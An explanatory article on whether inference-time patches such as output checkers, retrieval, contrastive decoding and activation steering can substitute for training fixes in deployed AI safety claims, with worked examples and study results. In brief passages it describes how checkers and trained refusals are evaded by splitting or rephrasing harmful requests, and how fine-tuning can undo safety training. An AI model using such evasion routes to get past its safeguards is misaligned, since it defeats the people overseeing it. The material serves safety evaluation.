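# Do inference-time patches substitute for training fixes in deployed safety claims?

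## What is an inference-time patch, and what would it mean for one to replace a training fix?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers, and the companies that build products on it, can make its output less false or less harmful in two ways. A training fix changes the model itself, through its training data or further training. An inference-time patch leaves the model unchanged and adds something that works at inference time, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. The patch might be an instruction placed before the user's question, a search through trusted documents, a different rule for picking words, or a second program that checks the answer before the user sees it.

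Developers cite both inference-time patches and training fixes in safety claims, which are statements that a named system keeps some harm below a stated rate. Whether a patch can support such a claim as well as a training fix depends on how each works and on what counts as equally good support.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your"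 and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, in the same order.

Some rule must then pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so on this input it always writes "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin criticize greedy text as generic and repetitive. They also find that plain sampling produces odd sentences, because very unlikely tokens are each rare but so numerous that it sometimes picks one. A common compromise is to divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

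Those settings differed only in how the model was run. Its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine which logits come out for which text, stayed the same.

Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model real text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the next word was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it was "that", the penalty is 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Two shorter stages follow. Instruction tuning uses example requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. A prompt, however long, changes the context and the activations, which are the intermediate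 values the model computes during a run, but it doesn't change the weights.

### False about the world, or false to the source

Pretraining teaches a model to produce probable text, which can be false. Researchers usually call the result hallucination, though they disagree about what the term covers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) splits it into factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the input. An invented court case is a factuality hallucination, and a summary of a doctor's note that adds a symptom missing from the note is a faithfulness hallucination.

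*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the training data or with the input, and treats plain factual error as a separate problem. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a user gives the model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

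*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination a benchmark adopts shapes what it measures. Different kinds of hallucination also call for different remedies. Bang and colleagues note that a model which declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less without becoming better informed, whereas a document search can supply the missing facts. For a safety claim, the broad definition, false or unsupported, is better because an outdated dose is no safer for a patient when it matches the training data.

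### Where a mitigation can act

| Place | What the developer or deployer does | Weights of the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters dangerous or unreliable text out before training | Changed |
| Further training | Trains on good answers and refusals, or on human preferences | Changed |
| Input | Adds instructions, or uses retrieval: searches a document collection and gives the results to the model before it answers | Unchanged |
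| Activations | Uses steering: adds a vector to the internal activations during the run | Unchanged |
| Decoding | Alters the logits or the picking rule; contrastive decoding, for instance, subtracts the scores of a weaker run | Unchanged |
| Output | Adds a checker, a separate model or rule that scores the answer and passes, edits or blocks it | Unchanged |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, sorts mitigations into five categories in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). "Capability limitation" tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and "behavioral alignment" trains it to refuse bad requests and keep to appropriate goals. Both change the model's weights. "Detection and intervention" monitors inputs, outputs or activations at run time and blocks or flags what it catches. "Access control" decides who may use which version,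 and "supporting ecosystem" measures help outsiders defend themselves. The Forum was concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and runaway autonomy rather than wrong answers about drug doses, which may be why the scheme has no category for retrieval or decoding rules. According to the Forum, methods for removing capabilities are still uncertain enough that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

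The table separates the changed and unchanged rows too cleanly. Most serious checkers are themselves trained. Google's ShieldGemma checkers have from 2 to 27 billion parameters (another word for weights), and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Even a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, needs training, and generally needs retraining for each new version of the model. Retrieval can also depend on training, since a developer can train a model to recognize when to look something up and which results to use. The search then happens at inference time but relies on a skill stored in the weights.

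Published surveys also draw the line in different places. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes ProFS, a method that edits a model's weights to reduce toxic text, because it does not use gradients, the calculations that drive ordinary training. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) classifies unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model) and pruning (deleting some of its weights) as inference-time methods. A simple test for a safety claim is to copy the weights to a bare machine and run them there. An improvement that disappears came from a patch rather than from the weights. The effects of ProFS and pruning remain because both change the weights, but a checker's effect disappears, however much training went into the checker.

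### Why deployers use patches

Retraining takes large datasets, many processors and time, while a new instruction or filter takes far less of each. Si and colleagues point out that a deployer can therefore respond quickly when someone discovers a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals). They add that the deployer can log every version of the patch, try it on part of the traffic, and withdraw it if it does more harm than good. Bai and colleagues add that rules differ between countries and change after a model's release. They also note that some checkers record the policy applied and the risk score for each query, which an auditor would find useful.

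A patch is often also the only option available. A hospital that rents a model through an API, the vendor's interface for selling access, usually can't reach the weights. It can still write instructions, attach its own documents and check the finished text. Researchers disagree somewhat about what else it can do. Si and colleagues hold that steering and changes to the logits need open weights, while Bai and colleagues place decoding among the controls that work on API-only models. The answer depends largely on the method. A vendor may let customers set a temperature, but a technique that rewrites every logit at every step needs access to every logit.

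A developer makes a training fix once, whereas a patch that calls a second model, or runs the first one twice, adds computation and delay to every answer. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that only a few had measured latency or memory. About half had no results for medium or large models. Unsafe output or jailbreaks were the target in 22 of the papers, and truthfulness received much less attention. They then tested eight methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Input methods tended to make output safer, but could worsen truthfulness and bias and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Internal methods did better on truthfulness and bias, but often made the models less useful in general. Output methods, chiefly decoding rules, brought modest gains and did little damage.

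### What a safety claim contains

Engineers in other fields put safety claims inside an assurance case. Part 2 of the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, *Systems and software engineering*, requires such a case to contain a top-level claim about a property of a system, an argument for the claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. It does not require any of these to be good, so a weak case can conform. The final draft of part 1 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) excludes assurance for a service in ongoing operation, which leaves a gap for patches because deployers add, tune and remove them while the service runs.

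In an invented example, a hospital states that "WardAssist 2.1, consisting of model M, a search of the hospital drug handbook and a dose checker, gives a wrong dose in at most 1 in 2,000 answers when pharmacists ask in English about adult patients." The system is WardAssist 2.1 with all three components, the harm is a wrong dose, the maximum rate is 1 in 2,000, and the conditions are that pharmacists ask the questions, in English, about adults. The evidence is a review of 6,000 answers drawn at random from such use, which found no wrong dose. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, the chance of finding no wrong dose in 6,000 answers would be (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000, or about 5%, so the review supports the claim at the customary 95% level of confidence. The assumptions are that the handbook is current, that the checker runs on every answer, and that the vendor has not replaced model M without telling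 the hospital. A vendor that only calls its product "hallucination-free" provides almost none of this information.

That claim is about the system with its patches included. If the checker is switched off, the 6,000 reviewed answers are evidence only about the system as it was before the change.

### Three senses of "substitute"

Suppose the vendor offers the hospital a retrained model, and the hospital wonders whether its dose checker could replace it. Let *r*(*s*, *D*) be the harm rate of system *s* on a set of cases *D*.

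In the weakest sense, a patch substitutes for a training fix if it gives **the same average benefit**, meaning that *r*(patched, *T*) is no higher than *r*(retrained, *T*) on the test set *T*. An ordinary benchmark can establish this.

A patch could replace a training fix by giving **the same benefit under distribution shift or pressure**. Distribution shift means that the cases in use differ from those in the test, for example by including children's doses, misspelt drug names or a new class of medicine. Pressure comes from users who try to defeat the safeguard. Here the inequality has to hold for every *D* in some stated range, and two systems that tie on *T* may perform very differently within that range. The Frontier Model Forum reports that people can get past a checker built from a prompted language model by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, and that they can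 also get past trained refusals by rephrasing or splitting a request.

Bai and colleagues nonetheless conclude that inference-time control "alone cannot substitute for robust underlying models". They may well be right, but they give little support for this conclusion. Their first example, that adaptive jailbreaks evade checkers, is relevant. Their second is that probing can recover knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. The Forum lists unlearning among the measures that alter weights, so this example counts at least as much against training fixes. Neither example compares a patch with a training fix on the same cases, which is the comparison the hospital needs.

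To replace a training fix, a patch must also be present in every copy and configuration of the model, so the inequality has to hold wherever the weights run. Patches in current products can fall far short of this, sometimes by design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release calls the pair "two configurations" of one model with different levels of safeguards. Being able to remove the safeguards is useful to a biomedical laboratory, but a claim that rests on Fable's safeguards cannot carry over to Mythos.

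Gaps in coverage can also be accidental, and small ones matter. Suppose the hospital's bare model gives a wrong dose in 1 answer in 100, the full system does so in 1 in 2,000, and an old ward app sends 5% of questions straight to the bare model. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or roughly 1 in 1,000, which is twice what the hospital claimed. More than half of the wrong doses come from the 5% of questions that bypass the full system.

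A training fix would have reached the old ward app, because the fix is in the model's weights. But it does not reach copies of the weights made before the fix, and further training may remove it. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

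## How does contrastive decoding work, and do its gains survive simple controls?

Contrastive decoding, a decoding patch, runs a model twice for every token, once normally and once under a handicap. It then subtracts the handicapped scores from the normal ones to pick the token. From 2022 onwards, researchers reported that it made stories more coherent, summaries more faithful and answers about images more accurate. Several groups have since compared it with controls unrelated to truth, such as an instruction to answer "Yes" more often. Most of the gains on images did not survive the comparison. The results on text are more varied, but good on some tasks.

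### Two runs and a subtraction

Researchers call the normal run the expert and the handicapped run the amateur. The amateur can be a smaller model, or the same model with a noisy picture, a misleading instruction or a missing document. For each candidate token the method computes

new logit = (1 + α) × expert logit − α × amateur logit

where α sets the strength of the contrast. At α = 0 nothing changes, and most work on images uses α = 1. The formula is the same as expert logit + α × (expert logit − amateur logit), so a token gains most if its score depends heavily on whatever the amateur lacks.

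Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a table with a cup but no fork on it. The expert gives "fork" a logit of 2.2 and "cup" 2.0, because tables in the training data often had forks on them, so greedy decoding picks "fork". Adding noise to the photograph lowers "cup" to 0.8 but "fork" only to 2.0, because that guess depended little on the picture. At α = 1, the new logits are 2 × 2.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 for "cup" and 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 for "fork", so greedy decoding now correctly picks "cup".

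This invented example works only because the noise lowered the score of "cup" more than that of "fork". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *CONCOR*, a benchmark for these methods, that the right token's lead over the wrong one changes by α times the difference between their expert–amateur gaps. Here that difference is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the noise had lowered the score of "fork" more, the subtraction would have strengthened the error.

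Subtraction alone can give the highest score to a token that is very unlikely under both models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, the paper that introduced the method, give the example of a nonsense token, "NetMessage". Their expert gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and their amateur 8 in 100 trillion, a ratio large enough to give it the highest contrast score of all. They therefore added a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose expert probability is less than β times that of the most probable token. They set β to 0.1, which is also the usual default in work on images. If the expert gives one token nearly all the probability, that token may be the only one left, and the contrast then cannot affect the choice.

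### From coherent stories to pictures

Li and colleagues paired a 13-billion-parameter expert model with a 125-million-parameter amateur. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so subtracting the small model's scores from the large model's should remove some of these faults. Human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a common method that samples only from the most probable tokens. The aim at this stage was better prose, and truthfulness was only incidental.

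Shi, Han and colleagues applied contrastive decoding to faithfulness in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). In their context-aware decoding, the amateur is the same model without the source document, so subtracting its scores favours whatever the document adds. They reported a 14.3% gain in factuality metrics for summaries by LLaMA, Meta's open model. Later that year, Chuang and colleagues removed the second run with *DoLa*, which takes the scores from the network's last layer and subtracts those from an earlier layer.

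The image versions differ mainly in how they weaken the amateur. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD; Leng et al., 2023) adds random noise to the picture. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD; Wang et al., 2024) puts a misleading instruction in the prompt, for example that the model is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID; Huo et al., 2024) keeps only the parts of the picture that receive the least attention in the early layers. All three aim to reduce object hallucination, in which a model reports something that is not in the picture. The gains could look substantial. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that accuracy on one set of questions rose from 83.6% to 87.8% when VCD was run with sampling.

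### A better score with more hallucinations

Those questions came from POPE, the standard yes/no test of object hallucination. Each question is about one object ("Is there a chair in the image?"), and the object is present in exactly half of the cases. The absent objects are either random, common in the whole photo collection ("popular"), or often found alongside the objects in the picture ("adversarial").

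Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about images. On the random questions from COCO, a widely used photo collection, the model answered "Yes" too rarely, 39.2% of the time when 50% would have been right. VCD raised this to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "Yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. SID moved the scores in the same directions by smaller amounts.

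Since exactly half of the answers should be "Yes", these figures also determine how many errors of each kind the model made. If *a* is the accuracy and *y* the share of "Yes" answers, the rate of "Yes" answers to questions about absent objects is *y* − *a* + 0.5.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Absent objects reported as present | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 2.1% | 23.7% |
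| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 35.3% | 8.7% |

On this test, object hallucination means answering "Yes" when asked about an absent object. The rate of these false answers almost quadrupled on the same questions where VCD improved the score. Accuracy rose because the model missed fewer real objects, which is a benefit, but not the one VCD is supposed to give. A developer who cited the 88.6% as evidence of less hallucination would be wrong, because hallucination increased.

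The drift towards "Yes" comes from the amateur, the run on the noisy picture. That run answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, because the noise hid the objects, and subtracting a run that leans towards "No" adds a lean towards "Yes". Yin and colleagues illustrate the effect of the noise with a question about how many uncut fruits a picture shows. The model wrongly answered four, and VCD did not change that answer. As the noise increased in the amateur run, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero. The noise was removing detail, whereas the method's rationale requires it to make the model invent extra fruit.

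They then tested two methods that could not improve the model's understanding of an image. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On the random COCO questions, the prompt scored 87.6% and the switching rule 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD. Both methods beat VCD on a 13-billion-parameter version of the model. On GQA's adversarial questions, where favouring "Yes" lowers the score, the switching rule dropped to 76.4%, similar to VCD's drop to 78.0%.

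### When sampling turns greedy

The tendency to answer "Yes" accounts for the gains over greedy decoding. Many published gains are measured against sampling, where the plausibility constraint alone produces some of the improvement.

Yin and colleagues give the example of a model asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" about a picture without one. The model assigned a probability of 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No", so greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. Applying the constraint without contrast, at the usual β = 0.1, sets the cutoff at 0.1 × 91.2%, or 9.12%. This removes "Yes", so sampling also always answers "No". The answer becomes more reliable even though the model's reading of the picture hasn't improved.

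On the random COCO questions, sampling scored 83.6%, sampling with only the constraint scored 85.4%, and greedy decoding scored 87.1%. The constraint therefore closed about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. It could not close the whole gap because, in a choice between two answers, it removes one only if its probability is below 1 in 11, so a wrong answer with a 20% probability can still be sampled.

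The constraint explains only part of the gain over sampling on these questions, where VCD reached 87.8%, although Yin and colleagues credit it with nearly all of the gain. The rest probably comes from the lean towards "Yes", which happens to help there. That lean cannot help on GQA's adversarial questions, where VCD scored 76.4% and the constraint alone scored 76.3%. A deployer can get the same kind of improvement by switching from sampling to greedy decoding, which changes one setting and needs no second run. An auditor should therefore ask for the greedy score beside any such gain.

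VCD also did badly on tests where there was no bias to correct. With greedy decoding, it cut the model's score on the perception part of MME, a broad test of image understanding, from 1,475 to 1,390.

### What the subtraction does inside the model

Yin and colleagues looked only at outputs, so the contrast could still carry a useful signal that the yes/no format obscures. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked for such a signal inside the model. A real correction should make "Yes" less likely when the object is absent and leave the answer unchanged when the object is present.

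They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 COCO questions in POPE, once as expert and once as amateur, and used the logit lens to read a provisional answer at every layer. The logit lens feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the model's output step, as if the computation had stopped there. This gives a "Yes" logit and a "No" logit for each layer. They took the difference between the two logits in each run, then subtracted the amateur's difference from the expert's to get the push that contrastive decoding would apply.

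In the VCD runs, the expert answered "Yes" wrongly about 257 absent objects and correctly about 3,453 present ones. At the output layer, VCD pushed 96.5% of the 257 hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". The average push was +3.32 on hallucinated answers and +3.60 on correct ones, both larger than the typical "Yes" answer's lead of 3.16 over "No". VCD favoured the correct answer in 52.3% of random pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

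The model did contain the information needed for a correction. Simple classifiers trained on the expert's activations could detect by layer 8 whether the object was in the picture, and predict by layer 12 whether the model would hallucinate. But the amateur's activations contained much of the same information, so most of it cancelled in the subtraction. To check that their test was sensitive, Bendre and colleagues ran it on an artificial push designed to be selective, and the figure that had been near chance rose to about 89%.

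The other two methods, ICD and SID, behaved differently. ICD pushed only 25.7% of hallucinated answers towards "Yes", but its average push was −0.17, far too weak to overturn a typical answer. SID pushed 79.7% of hallucinated answers towards "Yes", but it pushed correct answers about twice as hard. Given a random pair of one correct and one hallucinated answer, it favoured the correct one 69.1% of the time. Bendre and colleagues describe the contrastive correction as unrelated to hallucination at every layer, which fits VCD well. SID's figures look more like a faint signal alongside a large general push towards "Yes", with hallucination explaining less than 3% of the variation in its push.

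In a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the push with a constant, adding 0.84 to the lead of "Yes" over "No" on every question, whatever the picture. This scored 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They found 0.84 by searching on the same questions, which slightly inflates the score. But applying VCD's own average push to every question, with no search, also raised accuracy from VCD's 85.0% to 86.5%, so the part of VCD that responds to the individual picture was making the answers worse.

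### Captions and random numbers

A yes/no test can't show how a method affects free text. Researchers use CHAIR for that, which compares the objects named in a caption with those human annotators marked in the picture. One version of the score is the share of captions that name at least one absent object, so lower is better. Bendre and colleagues measured it on captions for 500 COCO images, with β = 0.1 wherever the constraint applied.

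| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. VCD and SID both include the constraint, so comparing them with the constraint alone isolates the effect of the contrast. On the two newer models, Qwen and InternVL, the contrast raised the share of captions with hallucinations by 3.5 to 6 percentage points. On LLaVA, SID beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points, but with 500 captions each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so that gap could easily be chance.

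In the last and crudest control, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced each method's contrastive adjustment with random numbers that had the same average and spread. On LLaVA, this noise did better than VCD (51.4% against 57.2%, where lower is better) and about as well as SID (51.5% against 51.8%). The random numbers were small, so the captions must have been close to what the constraint produces alone.

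This evidence is narrow. The models in the July study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, Yin and colleagues tested none larger than 13 billion, and the layer readings and the noise control come only from LLaVA, a 2023 model. Both studies concern objects, and CHAIR recognizes only 80 kinds of object and a fixed list of synonyms, so it would not detect an invented colour, a wrong count or a fracture that isn't on the X-ray. The results are good reason to distrust VCD's reported gains, but they can't show what a contrast would do in a much larger model or for other kinds of error.

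### A multiple-choice test

POPE's main flaw as a test of these methods is that a general push towards "Yes" can be mistaken for better object recognition. Chen and colleagues removed this flaw in November 2026 by asking which of five objects is in the picture, so a push that raises all five options equally doesn't change the model's answer. They used 2,000 COCO images, put the options in five different orders, and counted an image as correct if the model was right in at least three of them.

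| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

AvisC, which is new in this table, gives the amateur only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. AvisC and SID improved all four models, whereas VCD made all four worse. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD corrected 62 answers and spoiled 100, SID corrected 288 and spoiled 81, and AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled 15. Tripling α raised AvisC to 87.2% and lowered SID to 77.2%. SID's improvement is consistent with the layer readings, since once the general bias towards "Yes" cancels out, the weak signal beneath it can affect the answer.

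However, these gains are over sampling at a temperature of 1, which is a weak baseline. If the amateur had no preference among the five options, subtracting its equal logits at α = 1 would leave twice the expert's logits plus a constant. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, so accuracy would go up even though the contrast had corrected nothing. The POPE results in the same paper suggest that something like this may be happening. Under sampling, AvisC raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 83.1% to 84.5% and cut false "Yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. In the study by Bendre and colleagues, plain greedy decoding with the same model and the same 9,000 questions reached 85.5% accuracy with 5.7% false "Yes" answers. The setups may differ in small ways, but greedy decoding got the better result with one run of the model, while AvisC used two.

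Chen and colleagues report that the main differences between the methods remain when options are selected in other ways. The ranking, with VCD at the bottom and AvisC near the top, therefore looks fairly reliable. It is less clear how much AvisC improves on greedy decoding.

### Text-only models: better reasoning, worse recall

Contrastive decoding has a stronger record on text, where several studies began with greedy decoding as the baseline. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) used LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters as experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, contrastive decoding raised the largest expert's accuracy from 51.0% to 56.8%. The amateur was so small that it added only about 3% to the computation.

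They sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which scored 68.0% without the contrast and 74.0% with it. They also tested the plausibility constraint alone, the control that undermined much of the image work. It gave no benefit with many samples per problem, so the subtraction itself mattered here. In a hand check of 100 problems, the contrast led to slightly fewer skipped steps and misreadings, but more arithmetic errors.

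The benefit disappeared when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, and there was none on MATH, a much harder set of problems. Using a 7-billion-parameter amateur model lowered the GSM8K score, and doubling the strength of the contrast lowered it to 44.6%. Factual recall got slightly worse, falling from 72.2% to 69.9% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. A hospital worried about wrong doses would care more about recall than about word problems.

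A broader comparison makes the gain look smaller still. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 decoding methods on Llama 2, tuning each one for each task. One task was FActScore, which breaks a generated text into single statements and counts how many are true. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 44.7% with greedy decoding and 46.1% with contrastive decoding. Beam search, a much older method that tracks several candidate continuations and uses no contrast, scored 47.8% and also beat contrastive decoding on GSM8K. DoLa, the layer-subtracting method, scored only 36.4% on FActScore, and Shi and colleagues noticed that it often failed to end its answers properly with the chat model.

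DoLa and methods derived from it do better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains over plain decoding on all six of its main models (7 to 65 billion parameters), though none of them is recent. The two findings are compatible because the TruthfulQA scores in question are based on prewritten answers, so they don't penalize a method for failing to stop generating text at the right point.

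### When the document adds nothing

A stricter test of context-aware decoding separates the questions where it should help from those where it should leave the model's answer unchanged. For the second kind, Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, took questions that a model already answered correctly and confidently, and added a passage that either restated the answer or gave related facts that didn't settle the question. In both cases, the model should keep its original answer. They used greedy decoding throughout, on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

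When asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, the model correctly answered Michael Gambon without the attached passage. It gave the same answer under ordinary decoding with the passage, which also named Gambon. Context-aware decoding and two refinements of it all changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor, so the error came from the subtraction these methods use.

Their remedy is a gate applied at each token. If the runs with and without the passage largely agree and the run without it is confident, the gate uses the run without it. Otherwise, it uses the run with the passage if that run is decisive, and contrasts the two if not. Adding the gate to the three contrastive decoders raised accuracy on the controlled questions by 7 to 42 percentage points. They had tuned its thresholds on those questions for one 8-billion-parameter model, but the same settings worked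 on the other two models.

The gate used the contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens. When Tao and Agrawal removed the contrast in a smaller trial on four kinds of question, no score moved by more than one point. Nearly all the gain had come from choosing well between two ordinary runs. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) similarly applies a contrast to reasoning problems only at tokens where the model's confidence is low.

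Tao and Agrawal could not run the gate or the contrast on the two GPT-5 models they tested, because the API did not supply logits.

### A contrast that passes the random control

*DoubtLess* (2026) uses a contrast to shorten the long reasoning that recent models write before they answer. At each step, a 0.6-billion-parameter model runs in both a brief and a verbose mode, and the difference between its logits is used to adjust those of a 32-billion-parameter model. This shortened the reasoning by 31%. When the experimenters kept the adjustments the same size but assigned them to random tokens as a control, the reasoning shortened by only 1%. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the subtraction, which the noise control failed to show for VCD. Average time per problem fell from 156 to 119 seconds, but this gain in speed cannot support a claim about false answers.

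Contrastive decoding can also change a model's weights if its output is used as training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a fully trained model as the expert and the same model after pretraining alone as the amateur, then trains other models on the text the pair generates. The newly trained models don't need the subtraction at inference time.

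## Does steering a model's internal activations fix one fault without causing another?

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations partway through its computation, whereas contrastive decoding adjusts the model's scores after they are computed. Steering has reduced false and unfaithful answers on several tests, usually with little effect on unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. It has done more harm to closely related behaviour. For example, models steered to follow a supplied document did worse when the document was irrelevant.

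### Adding a vector

A token's activations after any one layer form a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which researchers treat as a point in space. To build a steering vector, a developer runs the model on examples of good and bad behaviour, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean activation on good examples − mean activation on bad examples

While the model runs, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with

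h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards the bad examples.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the developer wanted the model to follow the document it is given. Answers that follow the document have activations (5, 3) and (3, 3), which average (4, 3). Answers that ignore it have (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). At α = 0.5, half of this vector is added to each new activation, so (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2.5).

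Steering can cause side effects here in two ways. It changes the second number as well as the first, so any other behaviour that depends on the second number may change. It also gives the model the same push whatever the document contains, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the document is relevant to the question.

### From style to truthfulness

Early steering vectors changed a model's writing style. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied steering to truthfulness, using questions from TruthfulQA. They recorded activations in LLaMA-7B at each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, and trained a small classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time, so the activations held information about truth that the model's answers often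 did not reflect. The researchers then steered only the heads with the most accurate classifiers.

Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.7% to 66.6% on Alpaca and from 55.6% to 88.6% on Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Because a model can avoid falsehood by replying "I have no comment" to every question, Li and colleagues also multiplied the truthful share by the informative share. Vicuna's combined score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% and that some of the gain in truthfulness came from saying less.

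Steering passed the kind of control that the image methods failed. On the original LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference of means raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction reached only 31.2%. In a separate comparison that drew on 5% of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, but a simpler patch, putting sample questions and answers in the prompt, scored 49.5%. The same steering vectors also raised multiple-choice accuracy on three other datasets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, so part of the benefit carried over to new questions.

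This form of steering can also be built into the model's weights, so that it is no longer a separate patch. The added vector is constant, so a developer can write it into the model's biases, which are among its weights. Li and colleagues published a model edited in this way. The edited model performs the same computation as the steered one, so every copy has both the intended effect and the side effects without needing extra steering code.

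### Three tests for side effects

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, asked whether steering changes only what it is meant to change. They compared five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested whether steering preserved

- unrelated abilities, such as fluency, general knowledge and school maths
- closely related behaviour, on ordinary inputs
- the same related behaviour under distribution shift

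In their hallucination experiment, the aim was to make the model follow a supplied passage, even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. One question was who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, the American college title. The true answer is Arkansas. To measure the intended effect, they supplied a passage stating that Duke had won and counted "Duke" as correct. The related behaviour was answering from memory, so with no passage the model should say Arkansas. For the shift, they supplied a true but irrelevant passage stating that Kentucky won in 1996, and the model should still say Arkansas.

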